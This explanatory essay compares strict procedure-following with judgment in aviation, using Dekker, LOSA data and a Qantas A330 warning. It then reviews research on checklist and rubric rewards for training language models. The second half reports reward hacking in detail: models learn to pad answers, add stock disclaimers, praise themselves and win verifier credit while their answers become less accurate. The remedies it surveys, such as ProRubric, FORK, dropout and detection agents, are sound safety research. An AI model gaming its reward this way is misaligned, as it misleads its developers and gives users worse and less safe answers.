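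Dekker also argues that people often can't follow every rule and still finish the job, which is why unions can disrupt a workplace by "working to rule". Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to fix several faults without the right parts. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that the job was done. The mechanics' case is good evidence that practice differs from the rules, but it doesn't show that their workarounds are as safe as the written procedure.

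The weakest premise is about naval aircraft carriers, which have a remarkable safety record although researchers found little of their work written down. Carrier crews repeat the same launches and landings day after day, so their unwritten routines may be as fixed as any manual. Their record is evidence that people can work safely without written procedures, but it doesn't show that improvising is safe.

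The last premise is that following a procedure can kill people. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were those who kept carrying their tools, as their organization required. Such cases show that the danger exists, but Dekker chose them because they ended badly, so they share the flaw of the accident statistics. His other main example, Swissair 111, relies on a 1999 newspaper account in which the captain insisted on checklists while the first officer wanted to descend quickly. Neither course would have got the aircraft down in time.

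Dekker therefore makes a good case that departures from procedure are common and sometimes necessary, but not that people should depart more often. Whether they should depends on how often procedures fit the situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a procedure fits 1,000 emergencies and does not fit another 50.

| Crews | Depart although the procedure fits (of 1,000) | Follow it although it does not fit (of 50) |
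|---|---|---|
| Under strict rules | 10 | 30 |
| Under loose rules | 100 | 10 |
| Under loose rules, with better judgment | 10 | 10 |

Loosening the rules prevents 20 errors of wrongly following a procedure but adds 90 of wrongly departing from one, so it is worthwhile only if the first kind of error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as the second. Strict adherence is a good default where procedures usually fit the situation. Better judgment reduces one kind of error without increasing the other, so Dekker wants organizations to train people in when and how to adapt, though he admitted in 2003 that nobody knew quite how to do this.

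### The case for strict adherence

Supporters of strict adherence argue that engineers write a procedure over months, using test data and records of earlier failures, while a crew deciding whether to depart from it has minutes, partial information and stress affecting its reasoning. A step that looks pointless in the cockpit may guard against something the crew has never heard of. Departures also make it harder for a second pilot to catch errors, because the two pilots no longer share a standard to check against.

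Some rules should have no exceptions. In Safety+Health, the safety consultant Corrie Pitzer gives an example from the South African military, where soldiers boarding a helicopter must point their rifles down. A soldier gains almost nothing by considering whether today is an exception, and an accidental shot upward could bring down the aircraft.

Supporters often cite accident figures. NBAA (2015), the US business aviation association, refers to a Boeing study of more than 138 accidents, which found that pilots' failure to follow standard procedures was the primary cause of 80% of them. This figure has the flaw that Dekker identified. A better source is the line operations safety audit (LOSA), in which observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. By 2013 the organization that runs these audits had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Werfelman (2013), in *Intentionally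 Noncompliant*, reports that crews who deliberately departed from procedures were two to three times as likely to make other errors or mismanage threats. AIN's *Rogue Pilots or Just Bad Procedures* (2018) explains that the comparison is between flights with at least two deliberate departures and flights with none.

This comparison answers Dekker's objection, because most of the flights in it ended normally. It doesn't show that the departures caused the other errors. Careless crews probably depart from procedure more often and also make more errors, and a rushed flight gives any crew more reason to cut corners and more chances to make mistakes. The absolute risk also seems small. The Mobility Forum's *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety* (2024) reports that 10% of US military airlift flights had at least one deliberate departure that the crew mismanaged, and that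 these rarely left the aircraft in an unsafe state. The command used the data to simplify its checklists.

Supporters also argue that each tolerated departure makes the next one easier. Dekker agrees. He explains that organizations write rules for the worst case, so on most days people can ignore part of a rule without harm. A departure that succeeds becomes normal, and the next one is again only a small step further. Eventually people no longer see what they do as a departure. A study of construction crews, *The Impact of Coworkers' Safety Violations on an Individual Worker*, found that workers who saw more violations by their colleagues were more likely to commit them, though colleagues also share deadlines and supervisors, which could explain part of the link.

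Supporters of adherence want managers to respond to this drift by stopping violations early, while Dekker wants them to find out why people depart from procedures. Research on deliberate rule-breaking gives Dekker some support. The Government of Alberta's *When good workers ignore the rules* finds that most workers care about safety, and that the causes of violations often lie in the procedures, the training or the workplace. If so, punishing people for breaking a bad rule leaves it in place for the next worker. Once an organization has fixed the rule, the case for enforcing it is much stronger.

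### Two models of safety rules

*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and finds two opposing models. In the first, experts write fixed rules in advance and managers impose them, treating violations as bad behavior to suppress. In the second, rules grow out of the work itself, and competence largely means adapting them to circumstances. The evidence comes from psychology, sociology, ethnography, organizational studies and behavioral economics.

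*The fog of work*, by Hartley, Dainty and colleagues, summarizes the review as finding that fixed rules are good for novices and for cases where breaking a rule has extreme consequences, but that they handle anomalies poorly and can lead to a culture of blame. Rules that workers develop themselves deal better with ambiguous situations, but are harder to audit and for novices to learn.

Hartley and colleagues then studied how people in healthcare, construction and logistics use rules, through interviews and 25 days of observation in each organization. Workers mixed the two models. Delivery drivers, for example, combined formal training in lifting with tricks from colleagues, and asked for help with a heavy object if somebody was nearby and free. The study did not measure which mixture prevents the most injuries.

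A rule's wording also affects how often people need to depart from it. *Safety regulation* (Hale, Borys and Adams) distinguishes goals ("drive safely"), process rules, which specify how to reach a decision ("assess the risks before starting a new task"), and action rules, which specify the behavior ("wear a hard hat on the site"). Action rules are the easiest to check, but they have the most exceptions. After an accident that no rule covered, regulators tend to add another action rule, which has its own exceptions. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) uses "irony" for a remedy that makes a problem worse, and applies the term to the field's reliance on procedures and training.

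Hale and colleagues do not reject action rules. When people have little time to decide, as in most emergencies, there is strong pressure to settle the action beforehand. When a situation is new and no action rule fits, people need expertise to work out what to do. A crew with a known emergency and no time should therefore follow the list, while a crew with a new emergency and some time has more reason to depart from it. Knowing which of these situations they are in is harder for a crew than applying this advice.

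### The A330 cabin-pressure warning

A Qantas Airbus A330 left Sydney for Perth on the evening of February 4, 2021, with 71 people on board. The captain had just returned from a long pandemic furlough and had flown an A330 for about four hours in the previous 90 days. Just before 1 a.m. on February 5, at 40,000 feet, a red warning appeared on the ECAM display. The cabin altitude (the height at which the outside air would be as thin as the air in the cabin) had passed 9,550 feet. The displayed procedure began with putting on oxygen masks and then called for an emergency descent.

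*Cabin depressurisation involving Airbus A330, VH-EBK* (ATSB, 2023) describes how the pilots looked at the cabin pressure display, which showed everything as normal.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:32 | The sensor that controls cabin pressure freezes at about 7,100 feet, and the cabin slowly begins to lose pressure |
| 0:53 | The backup controller triggers the warning |
| 0:54 | The cabin manager calls because the cabin lights and seatbelt signs have come on |
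| 0:56 | The first officer recalls guidance in a manual, which the pilots read and discuss |
| 1:00 | The pilots put on their masks |
| 1:02 | They decide to act on the procedure, but with an ordinary descent and a diversion to Adelaide |
| 1:05 | The descent begins |
| 1:06–1:07 | The display jumps to about 12,400 feet, and the crew begins an emergency descent |
| 2:02 | The aircraft lands safely in Adelaide |

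The captain had two reasons to doubt the warning. The display was normal, and an advisory that usually comes on before the warning, at 8,800 feet, had not appeared. Both depended on the same frozen sensor, so they were not independent evidence. The first officer leaned towards following the procedure.

Airbus had known about this weakness since 2006, when the crew of an A320 got the same warning while the display looked normal. That crew also thought the warning was false, but put on masks anyway. They learned it was real 18 minutes later, when the cabin crew told them the passengers' masks had dropped. Airbus then added a preamble to the procedure in its operating manual, telling crews to rely on the warning even if the display did not confirm it, because the two might use different sensors.

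The preamble did not appear among the read-do steps on ECAM, so pilots had to remember it. It also contradicted what they had learned elsewhere. Airbus's general rule was to confirm an alert before acting on it. Qantas required the same in a June 2020 memo, but added that crews should treat an alert as real unless they could positively confirm it was false. The simulator could produce this warning only together with abnormal pressure readings, so every such warning in practice sessions came with confirmation. In a small survey afterwards, few of the airline's A330 pilots seemed to know about the exception.

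In Dekker's terms, the crew's delay was both kinds of failure. The pilots departed from the specific procedure for this warning by following the general rule to confirm first. Telling them to follow procedures more strictly would not have helped, because the two conflicted.

The case still supports strict adherence in one respect, because the engineers knew that the display could be wrong and the pilots could not discover this from the instruments they were consulting. The preamble failed because of where Airbus put it. Airbus counted seven similar events since 2016, and the crew seems not to have applied the preamble in two of them, or three of eight including the Qantas flight. The ATSB concluded that a checklist must include every essential part of its procedure. Software that would have prevented the pressure loss had existed since 2012, but Qantas was installing it only when a controller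 needed replacement.

### Judging a departure by what the crew knew

Because the flight ended safely, the crew may look like careful pilots who checked before diving. *Bending the rules* (2016) points out that a deliberate failure to follow procedures counts as a violation when it goes wrong and may count as initiative when it succeeds. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, makes this worse. In a 1991 experiment, Robert Caplan and colleagues gave 112 anesthesiologists accounts of cases that had harmed patients, in versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

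The bias affects judgments of rules as well as people. Mascini, who asked the staff of a coke factory why they broke safety rules, argues that disaster inquiries wrongly assume the rules were good and the rule-breakers wrong, partly because investigators already know what happened. Reviewers can reduce the bias by listing what the crew could see at each moment and judging the decision before learning the outcome. They should also examine departures from procedure that ended well, as LOSA observers do.

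A fair standard has to weigh the two possible errors. Let p be the probability, on what the crew knows, that the procedure does not fit. Let F be the harm of following it when it doesn't fit, and D the harm of departing from it when it does. Departing is the better choice only when pF is greater than (1 − p)D, which means that

p > D / (F + D)

On the A330, putting on masks for a false alarm would have meant a few minutes of discomfort, while leaving them off in a real emergency could have impaired both pilots. If the second harm was 1,000 times the first, the pilots needed to be more than 99.9% sure that the warning was false. They disagreed about whether it was, so they were far from that sure. Given what they knew, leaving the masks off was a bad decision, even though nobody was hurt. On Qantas 32, following the fuel procedure risked more than refusing it. If following it with damaged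 pipes was ten times as harmful as refusing it with intact ones, a chance of about 9% that the pipes were damaged was enough to justify refusing, and the crew had already seen the leak.

Steps in the same procedure can warrant very different amounts of evidence before a crew acts. An unnecessary emergency descent is much more disruptive than putting on a mask unnecessarily, so the A330 crew had a better excuse for delaying the descent than for going without masks. An ATSB official made a similar point when the report came out, saying that masks would have given the pilots time to investigate the conflicting information.

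### Building judgment into procedures

Designers can put this reasoning into the list by placing quick protective steps first and any decision after them. At a decision item, the crew judges something specific. In the redesigned smoke checklists, for example, pilots judge whether they can see the source and put it out. An exit condition states when to stop or skip part of a list. The list used on US Airways 1549 needed one for aircraft too low to reach the restart speed. Both kinds of item take time and add a chance of choosing wrongly, so they are worth including only where the right action differs between cases.

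Crews sometimes need a reason to follow a procedure instead of their own judgment. A line on the A330's display stating that the pressure reading might be wrong would have removed the captain's main ground for doubt. Qantas instead rewrote its techniques manual. Under the new text, crews must rely on the warning if it appears, whatever the display shows. If it does not appear, they should begin an emergency descent only after confirming that the cabin altitude is excessive and out of control. This is much clearer than the old wording, but crews still have to remember it.

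Training can also prepare pilots for situations that a procedure does not fit. Landman found that varied practice helps pilots cope with surprises, which suggests varying simulator sessions to break the pattern they had taught the A330 crew. Dekker describes "controlled shedding", in which an airline decides beforehand which tasks pilots should drop first when they have too much to do. The pilots still depart from the full procedure, but in an order the airline chose without time pressure.

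US airline rules let a captain deviate from prescribed procedures in an emergency that requires immediate decision and action, to the extent that safety requires. A captain like Sullenberger, who started the auxiliary power unit before the checklist called for it, therefore does not have to choose between following the rules and protecting the passengers. The captain must then send a written report, which gives the airline and the regulator a chance to change a procedure that did not fit the emergency. But legal authority does not help a captain recognize when a departure is wise. The A330's pilots had the authority to act but did not have enough information about their sensors.

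## Checklists and rubrics as training signals for AI models

In 2025, AI researchers began using checklists to grade the answers of models in training. A second AI model checks each answer against the list, item by item, and the resulting score determines how the first model changes. Models trained this way follow detailed instructions better. Several have also learned to earn points on individual items while their answers got worse overall.

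### How a list becomes a reward

A language model writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece using probabilities learned from a large amount of text. Developers adjust those probabilities to make the model's answers useful. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer receives a number called a reward, and a training program makes high-reward answers more probable.

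For a mathematics problem, a computer can calculate the reward by comparing the answer with the correct one. A request for medical advice has no such answer key, so developers use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for that question. A verifier, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

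R = (Σ⁺ wₖgₖ + Σ⁻ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, positive for wanted criteria and negative for unwanted ones. gₖ is 1 if the verifier finds criterion k in the answer and 0 if not. Σ⁺ sums over the wanted criteria and Σ⁻ over the unwanted ones. The answer gets credit for an unwanted criterion's weight when that criterion is absent.

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. Answer A says only that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent medical care. Answer B gives tips for home care and adds that parents should call a doctor if they are worried. The rubric and weights are invented.

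| Criterion | Weight | In answer A? | In answer B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent care for a baby under three months | 5 | Yes | No |
| Fluids | 2 | No | Yes |
| How to take a temperature | 2 | No | Yes |
| Light clothing | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin, which can harm children | −3 | No | No |

The weights add up to 14. Answer A earns 5 points for the urgent-care advice and 3 for not recommending aspirin, so its reward is 8/14, or 0.57. Answer B earns 9 points, or 0.64, although it leaves out the one piece of advice that could save the baby's life. If the verifier wrongly accepts "call a doctor if you are worried" as urgent-care advice, B scores 1.0. B could also add ten paragraphs of padding, or a false claim that no criterion covers, without losing points.

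Most of the experiments described here used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 16. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more probable. Only differences within the group matter, so if A and B were in the same group, training would favor answers like B.

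Having experts write rubrics is slow and expensive. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used language models instead. For each question, a model read a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria, and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

### Checklist feedback

Before rubrics, developers usually graded open-ended answers with a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. It returns a single number with no explanation. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposed reinforcement learning from checklist feedback instead.

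The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and had a large model write a checklist for each. When they asked for a checklist directly, the model risked repeating the instruction in pieces. It worked better to have smaller models write answers of varying quality, then ask the large model to list every way an answer could fail. When the researchers compared the checklists by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred the ones based on these answers 56% of the time and the ones requested directly 38%. The large model also weighted each item from 0 to 100.

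The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It wrote two answers to each instruction. The large model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains a given word, the large model also wrote that program, and the program's result counted as much as the averaged score.

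Using both the program and the large model with a checklist helps because they make different mistakes. When the task was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave full marks to a string of garbled text in several languages, while the large model with the checklist gave it zero. Without the checklist, the same model gave 100 to both the garbled text and a correct translation.

The researchers then scored each answer by the weighted average of its item scores. They kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item, and used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This method uses answers written before training starts, so the model has less opportunity to find weaknesses in the checklist than under GRPO, where it keeps writing new answers and having them scored.

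Viswanathan and colleagues compared the result with models trained on two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether a model follows explicit constraints, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often its answers to ordinary requests are judged better than those of a reference model.

| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
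|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklist feedback | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

Checklist feedback was the only signal that improved the model on all five tests, but the paper's title is broader than its results. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, although its AlpacaEval lead shrank from 8.6 points to 4.4 after correcting for answer length. Checklists worked best where the user had stated requirements that a list could capture. They were worse than the reward models at predicting which of two answers people would prefer, especially on safety questions (71% correct, compared with 93% for Skywork). Viswanathan and colleagues warn against using checklists in place of safety training.

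In the researchers' early experiments, the model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can score well without being useful because it mentions many of the things a checklist asks about. The researchers saw this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model raises its training score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. They added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and suit the context in tone.

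A single item has limited influence on the score. On a checklist of five items, each with weight 100, it accounts for a fifth of the score. On a rubric with 30 such items, it would account for about 3%, and a model could easily make up for failing it.

### Verifiers that accept too much

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied how reward hacking can happen when the verifier misapplies the rubric or when the rubric itself is incomplete. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions, and separately on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models.

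To test how the verifier affects training, the researchers trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and another with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini is a cheap, older OpenAI model, while GPT-OSS-120B is stronger and costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On the original model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

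Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected because they found that the answers did not meet the criteria. With the weak verifier, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

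The rise during training is better evidence of hacking than the starting level. An inaccurate verifier credits some criteria by accident at any stage, which could explain much of the initial 39%, but accidental errors alone should not make the share climb. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share rose by a similar amount, about 25 points, so the rise isn't limited to the smallest model.

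Results on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, also suggest that training with the weak verifier hurt performance. The model trained with it improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The researchers had GPT-5.4 and a smaller model classify 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave credit and the panel did not. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the verifier credited something the answer had left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

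Even rare errors of this sort can push training in the wrong direction. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", which a verifier gives when it accepts a generic statement in place of the required information or action. An answer that omits what was required then ties with one that includes it, or scores higher because of other criteria, and GRPO can reinforce the worse answer.

This measure of error relies on a panel that is itself made of AI models. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 judgments in each field, using a score on which 100 means perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap is much smaller than the difference in exploitation suggests, though the experts graded answers from older models that had not learned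 to exploit a verifier. The researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three judges rejected it, so they regard their rates as lower bounds.

### What the rubric leaves out

Training with a stronger verifier did not ensure that judges would prefer the trained model when they judged without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked a panel of judges to compare the medical model trained with the strong verifier with the original model. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%.

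The judges without the rubric also scored both models on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original model's and better only in completeness. Training with the weak verifier lowered the overall score in medicine more than twice as much as training with the stronger one.

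These judges were not neutral, however. They were instructed to score conciseness, pay special attention to factual errors, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions probably explain some of the preference for the original model. Still, factual correctness fell, and a patient would also want a medical answer to be accurate.

To explain the decline, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items. By weight, 90.2% rewarded the answer for including something, such as a specific fact, a disclaimer or a particular format. Only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content, because a rubric writer can easily list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be false, bloated or misleading. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met for errors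 and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet with the same stock sentence every time.

The proposed explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. For a given question, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer and to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come from the model making more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues could test this directly by training another model on a rubric that gives errors more weight and checking whether quality drops, but they leave that for future work. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

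Other researchers have since found the same reversal in medicine, but not in every field. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a newer Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, trained three times in each field. Two AI judges, without access to a rubric, compared its answers with the original model's. In medicine, one judge preferred the original in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. Both almost always preferred the trained model in writing and usually preferred it in dialogue. In science, one judge preferred the original in 90% of pairs and the other in 1%, so the result depends on the judge.

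The same paper attributes the problem to adding up points rather than to incomplete rubrics. In the fever example, answer B's tips about fluids and clothing made up for its missing urgent-care advice. Before any training, the researchers tested this by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward.

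The model's scores then changed in the way these incentives suggest. After training, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench criteria specific to each question, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on broader criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

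Cutting answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged, so length was not the main cause. Putting the same criteria, word for word, into groups and awarding a group's points only to answers that met all of its criteria recovered a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five such groups and adds a clause to each that cancels its points for a serious failing, such as delaying urgent care. The score on the physicians' criteria reached 36.8, compared with 26.0 for ordinary rubric training, and the score on question-specific criteria also rose.

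This is good evidence that adding up points causes some of the loss. But 36.8 is far below the original model's 54.1, so most of the loss remains unexplained. The clauses that cancel points also add penalties that the rubric lacked, so the result also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation.

### Rewarding precision

Another remedy is to penalize padding and errors directly. An ordinary rubric score measures recall, the share of the wanted content that an answer includes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both factually correct and necessary. Their reward, called FORK, combines the two. With equal emphasis on each, the formula is

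F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while an answer with 0.7 on both scores 0.7. A model can't make up for low precision by adding more content.

The verifier decides whether a sentence is necessary by matching it to the rubric. Each criterion has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of the credit. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary.

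The medical model trained on the ordinary reward beat the original model in 10.6% of comparisons, while the one trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. The FORK model's answers were less than half as long as those from ordinary rubric training but met a similar share of the criteria. The judge in these comparisons used instructions written by Mahmoud and colleagues that favor accuracy and concision, which FORK also rewards. But judges with different instructions also preferred the FORK model to the original.

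When a rubric omits something important, FORK teaches the model to leave it out, because a sentence about it matches no criterion and counts as padding. The ordinary reward would give that sentence no credit but would not penalize it. FORK also relies on the verifier's judgments of necessity, which agreed only moderately with those of stronger models.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, they ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria but always keep at least three. They score every answer in a group on the same criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to look well organized, raises the score only on some steps.

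The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini was the verifier during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to outside test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for this model.

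| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late in training | Science, peak | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a model that scored about ten points higher than the dropout model did late in training. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop, perhaps because a strong judge is too expensive to run regularly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

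The gains in medicine may be partly noise, because nearly every result comes from a single run. In the only setting that was repeated, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2 late in training in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

Rubrics often state one requirement several times, which weakens dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together on only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a block solves this, and improved the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most did slightly worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, but the test was a single run of a simplified version of that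 method.

Dropout can't fill a coverage gap. If no criterion penalizes a false claim, no random selection of the criteria will penalize it either.

### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can look for those gaps in advance. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics that language models had written for impossible tasks, where an answer is wrong if it confidently goes beyond a limited set of permissible claims. In a set of 45 difficult cases, answers designed to exploit the rubrics succeeded at least 36% of the time, whichever model had written the rubrics. They never succeeded against rubrics that faithfully stated which claims were allowed. The exact rates are unreliable, because the same rubrics and answers gave rates of 33%, 76% or 67% when only the configuration of the system that checked for exploitation changed.

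*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves a rubric using answers that exploit its gaps. One AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. For a question about the capital of France, an answer could name Paris but place it in Asia, and a rubric that checks only the name would give it full marks. A separate judge confirms that the defect is real, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without a change.

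The researchers measured rubric quality by how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, where guessing would be right half the time. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt were right 70.1% of the time, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. The number of criteria hardly changed (from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tests), so the gain came from better criteria.

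It was important for the attacking model to write an actual bad answer. Accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible weaknesses and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate defects. This suggests that asking a model to criticize its own rubric is a poor substitute for having it write answers that try to exploit the rubric.

The researchers also trained three small models on rubrics from each of five methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though most of the margins over the next best method were small. With the smallest model, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% for the original, 22.8% with the best competing method and 24.3% with the repaired rubrics. The repaired rubrics led on every measure that corrects for length or style, which indirectly suggests less padding, but the researchers did not measure reward hacking during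 training. Another limitation is that an attacker can find only the defects that it looks for and that the judge detects.

### Detecting when hacking starts

If a model's answers improve at first and get worse later, developers could stop training at the right moment, but the training reward keeps rising and so doesn't show when that is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test for detection methods by planting a known weakness in the reward. They added half a point whenever an answer contained a feature unrelated to quality, such as particular words or self-praise. They also recorded the score without this bonus to see when the two scores diverged.

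A model with 4 billion parameters exploited the bonus in six of eight settings. On HealthBench questions, it began exploiting a bonus for certain pleasant phrases at about step 68, but took until step 460 to exploit one for self-praise. The researchers found that exploitation began earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, because training for good answers then reinforced the feature too. In some cases, exploiting a bonus made answers worse. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus.

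Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones, hypothesizes what the model is exploiting, and searches for the step at which the exploitation started. The agent saw the overall score but not the bonus. Across the six runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps, compared with 33 to 70 for general-purpose coding agents. Simpler monitors that examined answers one step at a time missed three of the six cases. Detection is probably harder in practice, because each run contained a single planted weakness, whereas a real verifier has many that overlap. The agent also does not repair the reward.

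Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write an answer while it can see the rubric, then measure how much less probable that answer becomes under the model when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. The original medical model earned 75% of the available points when it could see the criteria and 25% when it could not, so there was a lot of room to improve. In training with the weak verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The verifier's score peaked at or near the end of training, so it did not indicate when to stop.

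This signal misses whatever the rubric leaves out, because it follows the score of a panel that grades against the same criteria. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the difference kept shrinking to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the model improves. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiments, the 8-billion-parameter model eventually earned 98% of the available reward on its medical training questions. When nearly every answer in a group gets nearly full marks, the remaining differences in score may have little to do with quality. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a second model to write new rubrics while the first learns to answer, so that the criteria keep separating good answers from bad ones.

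Changing the criteria during training creates a new risk, because a rubric writer rewarded for telling answers apart may choose criteria that capture only superficial differences. *EvoRubric* (2026) limits this by keeping a fixed base rubric alongside the changing criteria. It also rewards the rubric writer for valid criteria and for agreement with other proposed rubrics. *MetaRubric* alternates between training the model against a fixed version of the rubric for a number of steps and revising the rubric. It also makes the verifier look for evidence in the answer before giving credit. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that criteria became more concrete as training went on, which would make it harder for vague answers to score well.

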